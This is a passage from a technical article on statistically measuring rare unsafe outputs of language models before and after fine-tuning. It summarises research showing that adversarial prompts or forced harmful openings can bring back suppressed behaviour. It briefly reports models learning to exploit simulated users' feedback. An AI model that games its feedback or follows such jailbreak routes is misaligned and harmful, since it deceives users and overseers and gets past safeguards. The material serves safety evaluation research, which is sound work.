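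Whether rare behaviour enters training also depends on the sampling scheme. An earlier study that Eshuijs and colleagues build on generated 160 conversations per round, each from a different prompt, and trained on the ten best and the ten worst. Eshuijs and colleagues point out that even an unlikely strategy can enter training this way. A developer who wanted to penalise rare failures could use the same idea, but would have to generate many answers and discard most of them.

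The study also found that a low rate of exploitation before training did not guarantee a low rate afterwards. The Qwen1.5 models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all began with no measurable exploitation, yet the 4-billion model ended up worse than the two smallest in the family. Sampling 100 answers from each model before training did not reliably predict which ones would become exploitative. However, the users and their feedback were simulated, and none of the models was near the size of today's leading systems.

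### Behaviours made less likely but not removed

The optimum never reduces the probability of a possible failure to zero. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) prove in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, a suitable prompt can always bring such a failure back.

They treat the model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and an ill-behaved part, with a small weight w on the latter. The ill-behaved part must misbehave on average whatever the prompt. It must also remain distinguishable from the other part, so that each further sentence it produces is more probable under it than under the well-behaved part, by at least some amount d in average log-probability. Given these conditions, there is a prompt of

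(1/d) × (log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences after which the whole model's average behaviour is within ε of the ill-behaved part's guaranteed level, or worse.

The proof builds the prompt from text that the ill-behaved part would produce. Each sentence adds evidence that the text comes from that part, until the evidence outweighs the part's small initial weight, w. Because the required prompt length depends on w only through its logarithm, making the ill-behaved part much rarer gives little protection. Wolf and colleagues estimate d at between 5 and 20 for Meta's Llama 2 models. At those values, dividing w by 50 adds less than one sentence to the required prompt. Using a perfect safety score to pick the best of n answers also helps little, adding only log(n)/d sentences.

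From their experiments with Llama 2 13B Chat, they estimated that about three sentences should be enough, close to what they observed. The estimated d was about five times larger for this chat model than for the version without fine-tuning. They conjecture from this that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to trigger.

The theorem concerns the worst possible prompt, so it does not bound the failure probability on a fixed test set or how often ordinary users would happen to write a bad prompt. The mixture assumption is also strong, because a failure that occurs by chance once in a thousand answers need not come from a persistent ill-behaved part of the model that a prompt could bring out. Nobody knows how to extract such a part from a real model, so the experiments substituted a copy of the model fine-tuned to behave badly. The result covers only a model with frozen weights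 and no outside filter on its inputs or outputs.

### Changes confined to the opening words

A related weakness is that safety training can act mainly on the start of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat models with their pretrained versions token by token on harmful answers. For both Llama 2 7B and Google's Gemma 7B, the two versions differed mostly in the first few tokens.

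Starting the pretrained models' answers with the opening words of a refusal was almost enough to make the models appear safe. On 330 harmful requests, pretrained Llama 2 gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When the researchers started its answers with "I cannot", the rate fell to 16.4%, and with "I apologize, but I cannot" it fell to 2.1%. When they started the chat models' answers with the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50%.

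Qi and colleagues attribute this partly to another gap in the training signal. Once a model nearly always opens with a refusal, its samples almost never include an answer that begins harmfully, so reinforcement learning rarely penalises what comes next. Human-written examples rarely cover this case either, because people don't write answers that start to comply and then refuse. The researchers trained on such examples, which made the model more robust to several attacks.

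If safety training mostly makes a compliant opening less likely, it lowers the chance of failure without making the remaining failures any milder. An attacker who obtains such an opening, by sampling repeatedly or by writing the first words, would find that the model then behaves much as it did before the training. But forcing an answer to start with harmful text is a harsher test than waiting for the model to fail without forcing, and those unforced failures may be milder.

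The measurements come from models released in 2023 and 2024. Later papers mostly propose explanations or repairs for the effect. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimization all give early tokens a stronger training signal than later ones. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives a similar result for supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization. It argues that once an answer has begun as a refusal, the model already predicts the rest well, so the later tokens provide little training signal.

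Other work suggests that the information needed for a late refusal is already in the model. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's turn partway through an answer, and finds that the model's internal state at those tokens clearly separates harmful from harmless text. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before committing to an answer, and reports that the divergence then spreads over the assessment and peaks near the decision. It accepts Qi and colleagues' original finding as established for current models, so it isn't an independent check. Models that reason at length before answering may not fit the older pattern, because their first tokens come before the answer.

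### Limits on the share of large regressions

Some researchers have tried to include the tail in the fine-tuning objective. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) consider a developer who fine-tunes an already safe model on a new task and wants to keep it safe. For each harmful prompt in a safety dataset, they measure how much training has lowered the log-probability of a fixed safe answer. Many existing methods limit or penalise the average drop across the dataset.

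A limit on the average loss still permits large regressions on many prompts. If losses cannot be negative and their average is at most μ, a share α of prompts can still lose more than a threshold τ whenever ατ is less than μ. This happens, for instance, when that share of prompts has a loss slightly above τ and the rest have none. With an average of 0.1, 9% of prompts could lose more than 1, which means that the probability of their safe answer falls by more than 63%.

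The average does limit how many prompts could lose that much here, to at most μ/τ of them, or 10%. This limit no longer holds once some prompts improve. If nine prompts in ten gain 0.5 and the tenth loses 4.5, the average change is zero.

Entesari and Fazlyab therefore use a chance constraint, which allows at most a share α of prompts to have a loss above τ. The number of violations changes in whole steps, so it gives training no useful gradient. They replace this count with a ramp, max(1 + b(loss − τ), 0), that is never smaller than the count. At each step, they change the task's training direction only as much as needed to respect the limit.

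The main experiments set τ to 0.1, α to 0.05 and b to 10. With these values, the ramp equals ten times the loss, or zero for prompts that improved. The constraint therefore caps the average loss at 0.005, with improvements counted as zero. This is much stricter than capping an ordinary average, because gains on some prompts cannot offset losses on others. But a prompt with a large loss gets no more weight in the correction than one with a small loss, so the constraint targets the tail less than its name suggests.

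In the experiments, models first learned from 5,000 safe answers and then from a task dataset in which half the examples were harmful. A classifier scored one answer to each of 700 harmful prompts from 0 to 1, and scores above 0.4 counted as harmful. These are the results for Qwen 3.5 4B with a sentiment classification task:

| Model | Harmful answers | Median score | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
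|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 43.0% | 0.365 | 0.707 | 0.938 |
| After safety fine-tuning | 35.0% | 0.296 | 0.738 | 0.961 |
| After the task, no defence | 54.6% | 0.446 | 0.890 | 0.992 |
| After the task, with SafeLoRA | 36.3% | 0.298 | 0.721 | 0.970 |
| After the task, with AsFT | 37.1% | 0.287 | 0.774 | 0.965 |
| After the task, with the chance constraint | 34.0% | 0.272 | 0.726 | 0.947 |

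The chance constraint kept the model about as safe as it was before fine-tuning on the task. Two other defences, which restrict the direction of the weight changes, did almost as well. On the larger Qwen 3.5 9B, both had slightly lower harm rates and lower 90th percentiles than the chance constraint. The constraint's clearest advantage was on a mathematics task with the 4B model. All three methods kept harmful answers near 35%, but the constrained model solved 27% of the problems, compared with about 14% for the other two.

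The first two rows of the table are more directly about safety fine-tuning. There, it reduced the share of harmful answers, but the 90th percentile of the scores rose slightly. Each row is a single model, so the rise may be noise. The scores also come from one answer per prompt, and they measure the classifier's confidence, not the probability or severity of failure.

The constraint limits the loss on fixed safe answers, so a model can satisfy it even as failures become more common in its sampled answers. Suppose a prompt's failure probability rises from 0.1% to 9% and every safe answer becomes less likely by the same factor. The loss on the example answer is only about 0.09, still within the threshold of 0.1. Entesari and Fazlyab met this problem when they started from a safer version of the 4B model. It gave harmful answers to 20.4% of prompts before constrained training on the sentiment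 task and 37.8% afterward. They attribute the rise partly to the loss being an incomplete measure of safety and partly to thresholds they had tuned for a different starting model. They propose applying the constraint to the model's own generations in future work.

### Averaging the worst outcomes

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the mean of the worst fraction α of outcomes. With α = 0.1 and 100 scored answers, it is the average score of the worst ten. At α = 1 it is the ordinary average, and smaller values of α put more weight on the tail.

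The worst fraction of answers can be taken within each prompt or across prompts. Liu and colleagues take the worst answers to each prompt and average over prompts, so their objective targets rare bad outputs. Chaudhary and colleagues pool one answer to each of many prompts and train on the lowest-scoring ones, which tends to select difficult prompts. These are two of the meanings of "tail" in the first section, and a method that improves one does not necessarily improve the other.

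For yes-or-no failures, the per-prompt version does not improve when a prompt's failure probability p falls but stays above α. If a safe answer scores 1 and a failure 0, the prompt's CVaR is 1 − p/α when p is below α, and zero otherwise. At α = 0.1, cutting p from 50% to 20% gains nothing, because the worst tenth of answers still consists entirely of failures. Cutting p from 1% to zero raises the CVaR from 0.9 to 1, ten times the gain in the ordinary average. Graded scores reduce this problem. The training schedule of Chaudhary and colleagues should also help, since it starts with every answer in the batch and gradually narrows to the worst ones.

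The risk-averse method was tested on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with the task of continuing film reviews in a positive tone. On the reviews with the most negative openings, the average sentiment score was −2.61 for the original model, −1.16 after ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback and −0.44 after the risk-averse version. The results varied considerably over three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51 for the two trained versions, so the size of the risk-averse version's advantage is uncertain.

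Liu and colleagues provide a more direct comparison of averages and tails. They used Chaudhary's method to train separate copies of Pythia-70M, a model with only 70 million parameters, at different values of α. Higher scores are better:

| Trained on | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% | Sentiment, worst 20% | Sentiment, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worst 10% of answers | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
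| The worst 90% of answers | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |

On the safety task, the two copies differ by 0.4 over the worst 80% of answers, which is close to an overall average, but by 2.9 over the worst 20%. Two models with similar averages can therefore have different tails, depending on what their training rewarded. On the sentiment task, attention to the tail seems to have worsened results near the average, although results varied between runs by more than that difference. The scores come from the same kind of automatic scorer used in training, so some of the gains may reflect answers that score better without being safer.

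The worst fifth of answers is also much broader than the rare failures that matter at large volumes. A failure with a probability of 0.001 makes up only 0.5% of that fifth, and training still has to sample the failure before penalising it.

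## What a few samples per prompt can and cannot show

Rare failures are as hard to find in a finished model as they are during training. Many safety tests sample one answer per prompt, and a more careful test might sample five or ten. That is enough to estimate the mean failure rate but shows much less about the tail. Some common ways of interpreting these samples also make the tail appear to change when it hasn't.

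### Prompts with no observed failures

Suppose a model answers one prompt five times and every answer is safe. Setting the chance of n safe answers in a row, (1−p)^n, equal to 5% and solving for p gives the exact one-sided 95% upper bound:

Upper bound on p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If p were any higher, a run of n safe answers would have had less than a 5% chance.

| Safe answers in a row | Upper bound on p |
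|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |

For large n, the bound is close to 3/n. To show that a prompt fails less than once in a million answers, a developer would need about three million safe answers in a row.

Five safe answers leave it possible that p is near 45%, but they do not suggest that it is, so the bound should not be read as an estimate. A developer who has seen similar prompts fail very rarely could reasonably expect a much lower p, but that expectation would come from the other prompts and an assumption that this one resembles them.

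### Many prompts with a few answers each

Suppose the developer tests 1,000 prompts with five answers each and finds no failures. With n = 5,000, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.06%. This bound is valid for the average failure probability of the 1,000 prompts, however much they differ, because for a given average, a result with no failures is most likely when all the probabilities are equal.

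The bound on the worst of those prompts is still 45%. If one prompt produces failures 45% of the time and the rest never do, the average failure rate is 0.045%, which is within the pooled bound, and the test has a 5% chance of finding no failures. The 4,995 answers to other prompts provide no information about this one unless the developer assumes that the prompts resemble each other in some way.

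Developers often care about a larger population of prompts, from which the test prompts are a random sample. The upper bound on that population's average failure rate is higher than 0.06%. In the worst case, each prompt either always fails or never does, so the 5,000 answers provide no more information than one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts.

A fixed budget of answers therefore involves a trade-off. These are the 95% upper bounds when all 5,000 answers are safe:

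| Division of 5,000 answers | Average of tested prompts | Average of population | Worst tested prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 prompts, 1 answer each | 0.06% | 0.06% | 95% |
| 1,000 prompts, 5 answers each | 0.06% | 0.30% | 45% |
| 50 prompts, 100 answers each | 0.06% | 5.8% | 3.0% |

Pooling results across prompts gives an upper bound on how common bad prompts are. If the model gives five safe answers to each of 1,000 prompts, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that it fails half the time or more on at most 0.3% of the prompt population. But as many as 6% of prompts could have a failure probability of 1%.

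### What the counts reveal about the distribution

With one answer per prompt, we can estimate only the mean, E[p], as the earlier variance formula showed. With two, the share of prompts that fail both times estimates E[p²], and subtracting the square of the mean from that share gives an estimate of the variance of p.

*Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) illustrates this with coins. If many coins are each flipped twice, and about a quarter land heads twice, a quarter tails twice, and half heads once and tails once, then nearly all the coins must be close to fair. A mixture of biased coins would have produced more matching pairs.

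More generally, the chance of exactly j failures in n answers is

C(n, j) × E[p^j (1−p)^(n−j)]

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers out of n. Multiplying out the brackets leaves only powers of p up to p^n. The counts therefore depend on the distribution of p only through E[p], E[p²] and so on up to E[p^n], which statisticians call its first n moments. To estimate the k-th moment, Tian and colleagues take every possible group of k answers to a prompt, find the share of groups in which all k are failures, and average this share over the prompts.

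Two sets of prompts with the same first n moments produce the same counts on average, no matter how many prompts the developer tests. Here are two imaginary sets that share their first two moments:

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probabilities | 6% of prompts have p = 0.5, the rest never fail | 1% always fail, 8% have p = 0.25, the rest never fail |
| No failures in 2 answers | 95.5% | 95.5% |
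| One failure in 2 answers | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Two failures in 2 answers | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Three failures in 3 answers | 0.75% | 1.1% |
| Failure within 100 attempts | 6% | 9% |

Only set B has prompts that always fail, but two answers per prompt are not enough to distinguish it from set A, even with a million prompts. A third answer per prompt makes this possible, but only in a large test. With 1,000 prompts from each set, about 8 in set A and 11 in set B would fail all three times, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

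Tian and colleagues also prove a limit on how accurately any method can recover the distribution. They measure error by the earth mover's distance, which for two equally long lists of probabilities is the average gap between corresponding entries once both lists are sorted. For any method that uses n answers per prompt, there is some distribution on which the expected error exceeds 1/(4n), or 0.05 with five answers. With enough prompts, the error of their own method shrinks as 1/n, while the error of the obvious method, a histogram of the observed failure rates, shrinks only as 1/√n.

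That method breaks down if n is too large relative to the logarithm of the number of prompts, because the higher moments become too noisy to estimate. Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, show that maximum likelihood estimation avoids this problem. It searches all possible distributions for one that makes the observed counts most probable, and its error shrinks at the best possible rate over a much wider range of n. They also note that many different distributions can fit the same counts equally well.

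A test on airline data suggests that a few observations per item can give a good estimate of how a probability varies between items. Tian and colleagues took 25,156 flights, each with at least 50 records, and estimated how the chance of leaving at least 15 minutes late varied between flights. With six or ten records per flight, their estimated distribution closely matched the one from the full records. However, late departures are presumably much more common than failures of a safety-trained model.

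Earth mover's distance also gives little weight to errors that affect few prompts, even when those errors matter for safety. If 1% of prompts went from never failing to failing half the time, the distance would be only 0.005. An estimate could therefore score well while missing the whole tail.

### Estimating failure within N attempts

If each answer to a prompt has probability p of being undesired, the chance of no undesired answer in N attempts is (1−p)^N, which contains powers of p up to p^N. The expected share of prompts that fail within N attempts therefore depends on the first N moments of p across prompts. With n answers per prompt, an analyst can estimate that share without further assumptions only for N up to n.

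The standard estimator comes from code generation, where researchers ask how often at least one of several attempts solves a problem. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, call this quantity pass@k. In the terms used here, if c of the n answers to a prompt are failures, the estimate for that prompt is

1 − C(n−c, N) / C(n, N)

and the overall estimate is the average over prompts. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of N answers that contain no failure. For example, if one of ten answers fails, exactly half of the possible groups of five include it, so the estimate for N = 5 is 50%.

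Putting the observed failure rate into 1 − (1−p)^N instead would give 41% here, but Chen and colleagues warn that this shortcut is biased. The curve bends downwards, so overestimating p raises the result by less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. If the true p is 10%, the shortcut with ten answers per prompt and N = 5 would give 35% on average, when the true value is 41%. The group-counting estimator is right on average for every N up to n.

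Chen and colleagues generated 200 answers to each of 164 programming problems. Their model solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% within 100. If each attempt had the same 28.8% chance of success on every problem, the model would almost certainly have solved them all within 100 attempts, so the problems must have differed greatly in difficulty.

According to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), the estimator assumes that the n answers are independent draws from the model and that n is reasonably large relative to N. A small n makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, whereas breaking independence makes the estimate meaningless. The paper's example is an analyst who treats the test cases for one program as separate attempts. A safety analyst would make the same mistake by counting five harmful passages in one answer as five failures.

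When N is larger than n, the data alone leave much uncertain. Suppose each of 1,000 prompts has a failure probability of 0.0001. A test with five answers per prompt has a 61% chance of finding no failures, yet about 63% of the prompts would fail at least once in 10,000 attempts each. The 10,000-sample measurements by Angell and colleagues cover this range directly, and statistical models can extrapolate from smaller samples if the models' assumptions hold.

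### How detected failures grow with more samples

Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, tested how many more failures a few extra answers per prompt uncover. They gave four small models prompts from JailbreakBench, a public collection of harmful and benign requests. They used simple rules to detect refusals and harmful or instruction-like content, and counted a prompt as a successful attack if at least one of its k answers was classed as a success.

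For every model, the share of successful prompts rose as k went from 1 to 5, fastest at the start. Luo and Gowda conclude that about three answers per prompt reveal most of the harmful behaviour observable in practice.

The rise confirms that single answers miss failures, but the flattening is weak evidence for stopping at three. The gain from one more attempt after N attempts is E[p(1−p)^N], which shrinks as N grows for any distribution of p between 0 and 1. The curve has to flatten, even when most of the failures are still to come. Take a set in which 3% of prompts fail half the time and the other 97% fail once in a thousand answers:

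| Answers per prompt | Prompts with at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 3.4% |
| 1,000 | 64% |

The first five answers per prompt mostly expose the 3% of prompts that fail often. The curve then seems to level off before the rare failures, which are far more numerous, begin to appear.

There were also few successes. Three answers per prompt produced 16 for distilgpt2, an older model, and four for Gemma, one of the more strongly aligned models in the study. Those four were about 2% of Gemma's cases, and a 95% interval would run from roughly 0.5% to 5%, which is too wide to show how many more successes a fourth or fifth answer would add. The rules are also imperfect, as Luo and Gowda acknowledge, and each extra answer increases the chance that they flag a safe prompt by mistake.

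### Noise in observed failure rates

Small samples hide rare failures, but they also exaggerate the differences between prompts. If c of n answers to a prompt are failures, the earlier split of the variance becomes

Var(c/n) = Var(p) + E[p(1−p)]/n

Extra answers shrink only the second part, the sampling noise.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses this identity to decide how many answers to collect per question when the goal is a precise average. If the questions' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a second answer per question cuts the variance of the estimated average by a third, and four answers cut it by half. Even unlimited answers would cut it by only two thirds, because the variation between questions remains. After a few answers per question, it's better to add questions than more answers. This is good advice for estimating the mean but not for studying the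 tail, where the developer needs to know each prompt's failure probability more precisely.

Miller also warns against treating all the answers as independent when calculating an error margin. In the earlier set, 2% of prompts always fail and the rest never do. With 1,000 prompts and five answers each, the pooled calculation gives a standard error of 0.20 percentage points. The correct figure is 0.44, because the extra answers to each prompt add no information.

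For the tail, the main danger is that noise looks like real variation. Suppose every prompt has p = 0.2, so there is no spread at all, and fine-tuning lowers every p to 0.02. Five answers to each of 10,000 prompts would give these counts on average:

| Failures in 5 answers | Prompts before (p = 0.2) | Prompts after (p = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,277 | 9,039 |
| 1 | 4,096 | 922 |
| 2 | 2,048 | 38 |
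| 3 or more | 579 | 0.8 |

Before fine-tuning, 579 prompts appear to fail at least 60% of the time, although none has a true failure rate that high. After fine-tuning, almost none appear to, a drop of about 750-fold, even though fine-tuning divided every prompt's odds of failure by only about 12. A pure mean shift therefore looks like a large cut to the tail, and the apparent spread between prompts also falls.

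With at least two answers per prompt, an analyst can estimate the sampling noise and subtract it from the observed variance. If each prompt has n answers and r is its observed failure rate, the average of r(1−r)/(n−1) over the prompts is an unbiased estimate of the noise. In this example, the subtraction would leave a variance close to zero both before and after fine-tuning. The corrected variance can be slightly negative by chance, and it does not identify which prompts have high failure rates.

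The correction also works only on the probability scale, whereas variance compression is a change in log-odds. Observed rates of 0% and 100% have infinite log-odds, so a common fix is to add half a failure and half a safe answer to each prompt's counts. Every prompt with five safe answers out of five then gets log-odds of about −2.4, whether its true failure probability is one in ten or one in a billion. If fine-tuning moves most prompts into this group, their spread in log-odds appears to collapse even if the true spread hasn't changed.

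### Regression to the mean in the worst prompts

Comparing two distributions cannot show a developer what happened to particular prompts. Vinayak, Kong and Kakade (2019), in *Optimal Estimation of Change in a Population of Parameters*, imagine a population in which half the members have a probability of 0.25 and half have 0.75. If the two halves swap values, every member's probability changes by 0.5 but the distribution stays the same. Similarly, fine-tuning could reduce undesired behaviour on one group of prompts and increase it on another without visibly changing the distribution.

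Matching each prompt's answers before and after fine-tuning helps, but small samples still limit accuracy. Vinayak and colleagues prove that even the average size of the change per prompt is, in the worst case, as hard to estimate as the full joint distribution of before and after probabilities. When the number of answers per prompt, n, is small, the best achievable error in both cases shrinks only in proportion to 1/n.

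A developer who picks out the worst prompts and follows them can also see an improvement when the model has not changed. Suppose 100 prompts each have a 20% chance of failure, and a model answers each one five times. About six prompts will show at least three failures, with an average observed rate of 62%. If the same model then answers those six prompts five more times each, the average failure rate in the new answers will be about 20%, an apparent improvement of two thirds.

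The prompts that looked safest appear to get worse. About 33 of the 100 will have no failures in the first test, and their average failure rate will rise from 0% to about 20% in the second. Because the worst prompts also appear to improve, the developer could easily conclude that fine-tuning had narrowed the spread.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A prompt enters the worst group partly because of its failure probability and partly because of bad luck, which does not carry over to new answers. Real differences between prompts weaken the effect but do not remove it. For example, suppose 900 prompts have p = 0.05 and 100 have p = 0.5. About 51 prompts will show at least three failures in five answers, nearly all of them from the p = 0.5 group. Their observed failure rate will still drop from 69% to 49% when the same model answers again.

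The same effect can occur without anyone ranking the prompts. If a developer built a test set from prompts on which the old model failed once, the old model would do better on a second attempt. Comparing the new model's failure rate with the old model's original 100% would wrongly include this improvement in the measured effect of fine-tuning.

The developer can remove selection bias from the comparison by picking the worst prompts from one batch of the old model's answers, then drawing new answers from both models and comparing only the new ones. Some of the prompts will still have been chosen by luck. The developer can also pull each extreme estimate towards the average of the other prompts. Tian and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands heads twice in a population where nearly all coins appear to be fair. Its observed rate of heads is 100%, but its true probability is probably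 close to one half.

### Comparing worst-of-k scores

Severity scores raise a similar problem, since the highest score among k answers tends to rise with k. Suppose a judge scores three answers to one prompt at 90, 30 and 0. A single answer picked at random scores 40 on average. If two are picked at random, the higher score is 90 for two of the three possible pairs and 30 for the other, which averages 70. The highest score among all three is 90.

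A worst-of-10 score for one model therefore cannot be compared with a worst-of-3 score for another. If researchers have 10 answers per prompt from one model and 3 from the other, they can average the highest score over all groups of 3 from the 10 answers, as in the example. Estimating a worst-of-10 score from only 3 answers requires assumptions about the answers that were not sampled.

Even at the same k, the score mixes frequency with severity, as in the earlier example of refusals. One model might always give answers with a severity of 50, while another gives answers with a severity of 100 about 21% of the time and 0 otherwise. Both have an expected worst-of-3 of 50, but their average severities are 50 and 21.

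Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, report worst-of-3 scores for Gemma 3 4B, a model that accepts images and text. They deliberately damaged its safety by fine-tuning it on racist answers to questions about photographs of faces, then asked it 250 unrelated questions about images, three times each. Another model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for misalignment. The worst-of-3 score is the highest of the three scores for each question, averaged over all the questions.

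In the main version of the experiment, the average worst-of-3 score was 70.7 and the average of all three scores was 55.2. The 15.5-point gap comes entirely from how the researchers combined the scores for the same answers. Under both methods, with k always 3, misalignment rose with the number of parameters fine-tuning could adjust, and questions with images produced higher scores than text-only questions.

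Gulati and Raval also tried to repair the damaged model by fine-tuning it on about 2,000 safe examples from an unrelated subject. The worst-of-3 score fell 42%, from 70.7 to 40.8. They don't give the mean-of-3 score after the repair, so we can't tell whether the worst answers improved more than the average.

The worst-of-3 score only loosely limits what the average could be. Scores cannot be negative, so the mean of three scores is at least a third of the highest and at most equal to it. The repaired model's mean-of-3 score must therefore lie between 13.6 and 40.8, so its average misalignment fell by between 26% and 75%. The worst-of-3 score fell by 42%, which could be more or less than the fall in the average.

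## Statistical models for before-and-after comparisons

Most remedies for these sampling problems have to be planned before the test. To find out whether fine-tuning changed the tail as well as the mean, a developer should use the same prompts before and after fine-tuning, sample several answers to each prompt both times, and write down in advance which measures of the tail will count as the result.

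Listing the tail measures in advance matters because a developer has many to choose from. They could report the share of prompts on which the model fails more than 10%, 20% or 50% of the time, or the average failure rate on the worst 1%, 5% or 10% of prompts. If fine-tuning changed none of these six measures and each test had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, at least one would look significant 26% of the time. The measures overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 5%.

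### Pairing by prompt

Some prompts tend to draw failures from any model. If the two versions answered different prompts, one might get a harder set by chance. With the same prompts, this part of the error cancels. Miller gives the size of the gain:

Variance of the paired difference = variance with separate prompts − 2 Cov(x_A, x_B)/K

Here x_A and x_B are the two models' failure probabilities on the same prompt, and K is the number of prompts. In his example, the two models' scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5, and pairing cuts the variance by a third.

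Pairing helps less when fine-tuning removes nearly all failures, because failure rates close to zero can't covary much with the rates before fine-tuning. If the mean failure rate falls from 8% to 1% and each prompt is answered once before and once after fine-tuning, pairing can reduce the variance of the estimated change by at most 22%.

Miller also gives a formula for the number of prompts needed to detect a difference δ in the mean:

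K = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/n_A + σ_B²/n_B) / δ²

The first factor is about 7.85 for a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection. ω² is the variance of x_A − x_B between prompts, σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances of repeated answers to one prompt, and n_A and n_B are the numbers of answers per prompt. In one of his examples, which has 198 questions, increasing the answers per question from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. The formula covers differences in the mean, so a study of the tail needs a different calculation.

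### Prompts as the independent units

Repeated answers to one prompt are not separate evidence about other prompts, so the standard error should be based on the number of prompts, not the number of answers. The simplest way is to average each model's answers to each prompt, subtract one model's average from the other's, and calculate the standard error from the K differences, one per prompt. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) pairs averaged scores in this way to check whether ending a test early changes its result. A bootstrap, which recomputes the result on many random redraws of the data, should redraw whole prompts together with all their answers from both models.

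Prompts can also be related to each other, for instance if a test set wraps the same ten forbidden requests in ten jailbreak templates each. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of such relationships using school mathematics problems generated from templates. When 100 problems came from 100 different templates, the standard deviation of a model's score across draws of problems was 2.7 percentage points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. Error margins that treated the problems as independent stayed about the same width, so 95% confidence intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

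The usual correction multiplies the variance by the design effect, 1 + (v−1)ρ, where v is the number of problems per template and ρ is the correlation between problems from the same template. Qiu's estimate of ρ was 0.74, which makes the standard error 2.8 times as large with ten problems per template. Redrawing whole templates in a bootstrap is an alternative, but its coverage was only 85% with ten templates. Taking ρ from earlier results on other questions worked better, with coverage of 93% or more for scores based on single attempts. For the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, however, coverage was 76% with ten templates. The chance of at least one failure in N attempts is the same kind of quantity, so its error margins need particular care.

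Standard margins of error are also less reliable for small test sets, because they rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent observations is roughly normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with between 3 and 100 questions and found that these margins were usually too narrow. At 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. If 100 prompts produce no failures, the standard formula gives an interval of zero width. The simple Bayesian method the paper recommends, which starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, would give an interval from about 0.03% to 3.6%.

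Bowyer and colleagues draw the true values in their main simulations from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method assumes, which favours that method somewhat. They also tried other distributions and report that Bayesian coverage was generally no worse than that of the standard intervals. For a safety-trained model, though, a uniform starting assumption is hard to defend when applied to each prompt, because it puts the prompt's estimated failure probability at 14% even after five safe answers out of five. Learning the starting distribution from the other prompts would be better.

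### The beta-binomial model

The beta-binomial model does this for one model at a time. It assumes that each prompt's failure probability p comes from a Beta distribution with parameters α and β, and that the number of failures c in n answers then follows a binomial distribution. Averaging over all possible values of p gives the chance of seeing c failures on a randomly chosen prompt:

Pr(c) = C(n, c) × B(α+c, β+n−c) / B(α, β)

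where B(α, β) = Γ(α)Γ(β)/Γ(α+β). The analyst multiplies these chances over all the prompts and searches for the α and β that make the product largest.

Feng and colleagues warn that the shortcut of fitting a Beta curve to the prompts' observed failure rates treats those rates as free of noise, which is misleading when each prompt has few answers. They simulated the full method with 159 prompts, α = 0.4 and β = 4. Ten answers per prompt gave much more precise estimates than five, and 50 answers did almost as well as 1,000.

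The fitted mean failure rate is μ = α/(α+β). The overdispersion is

ρ = 1/(α+β+1)

which is also the correlation between two answers to the same prompt. The variance of the failure count is nμ(1−μ) × [1 + (n−1)ρ]. The bracket is the design effect again, with answers grouped by prompt instead of problems grouped by template. For the uneven and even models from earlier, both with a mean failure rate of 2%, ρ is 0.2 and 0.01.

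The fit also improves the estimates for individual prompts. For a prompt with c failures in n answers, the estimated failure rate is (α+c)/(α+β+n). With one failure in five answers, the observed rate is 20%, but the estimate is 12% in the uneven model and 2.9% in the even one.

A pure mean shift can lower ρ, so a fall in ρ between separate fits to the two versions should not be read as variance compression. For the four imaginary prompts with failure probabilities of 50%, 10%, 1% and 0.1%, dividing all the odds by 50 leaves the spread in log-odds unchanged but lowers ρ from 0.32 to 0.01. The spread in log-odds implied by the Beta curve is not a safe replacement, because when α is small it depends mostly on prompts that almost never fail, and a few answers reveal very little about those prompts.

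A Beta distribution can also have the wrong shape. The earlier sets A and B produce identical counts with two answers per prompt, and more than 90% of the prompts in each never fail. A Beta distribution with α = 0.032 and β = 1.032 reproduces those counts exactly, but it predicts that 15% of prompts will fail within 100 attempts and 21% within 1,000. The true figures after 1,000 attempts are 6% for set A and 9% for set B. The Beta distribution has no separate group of prompts that never fail, so it gives those prompts tiny failure probabilities and predicts that some of them will fail over many attempts.

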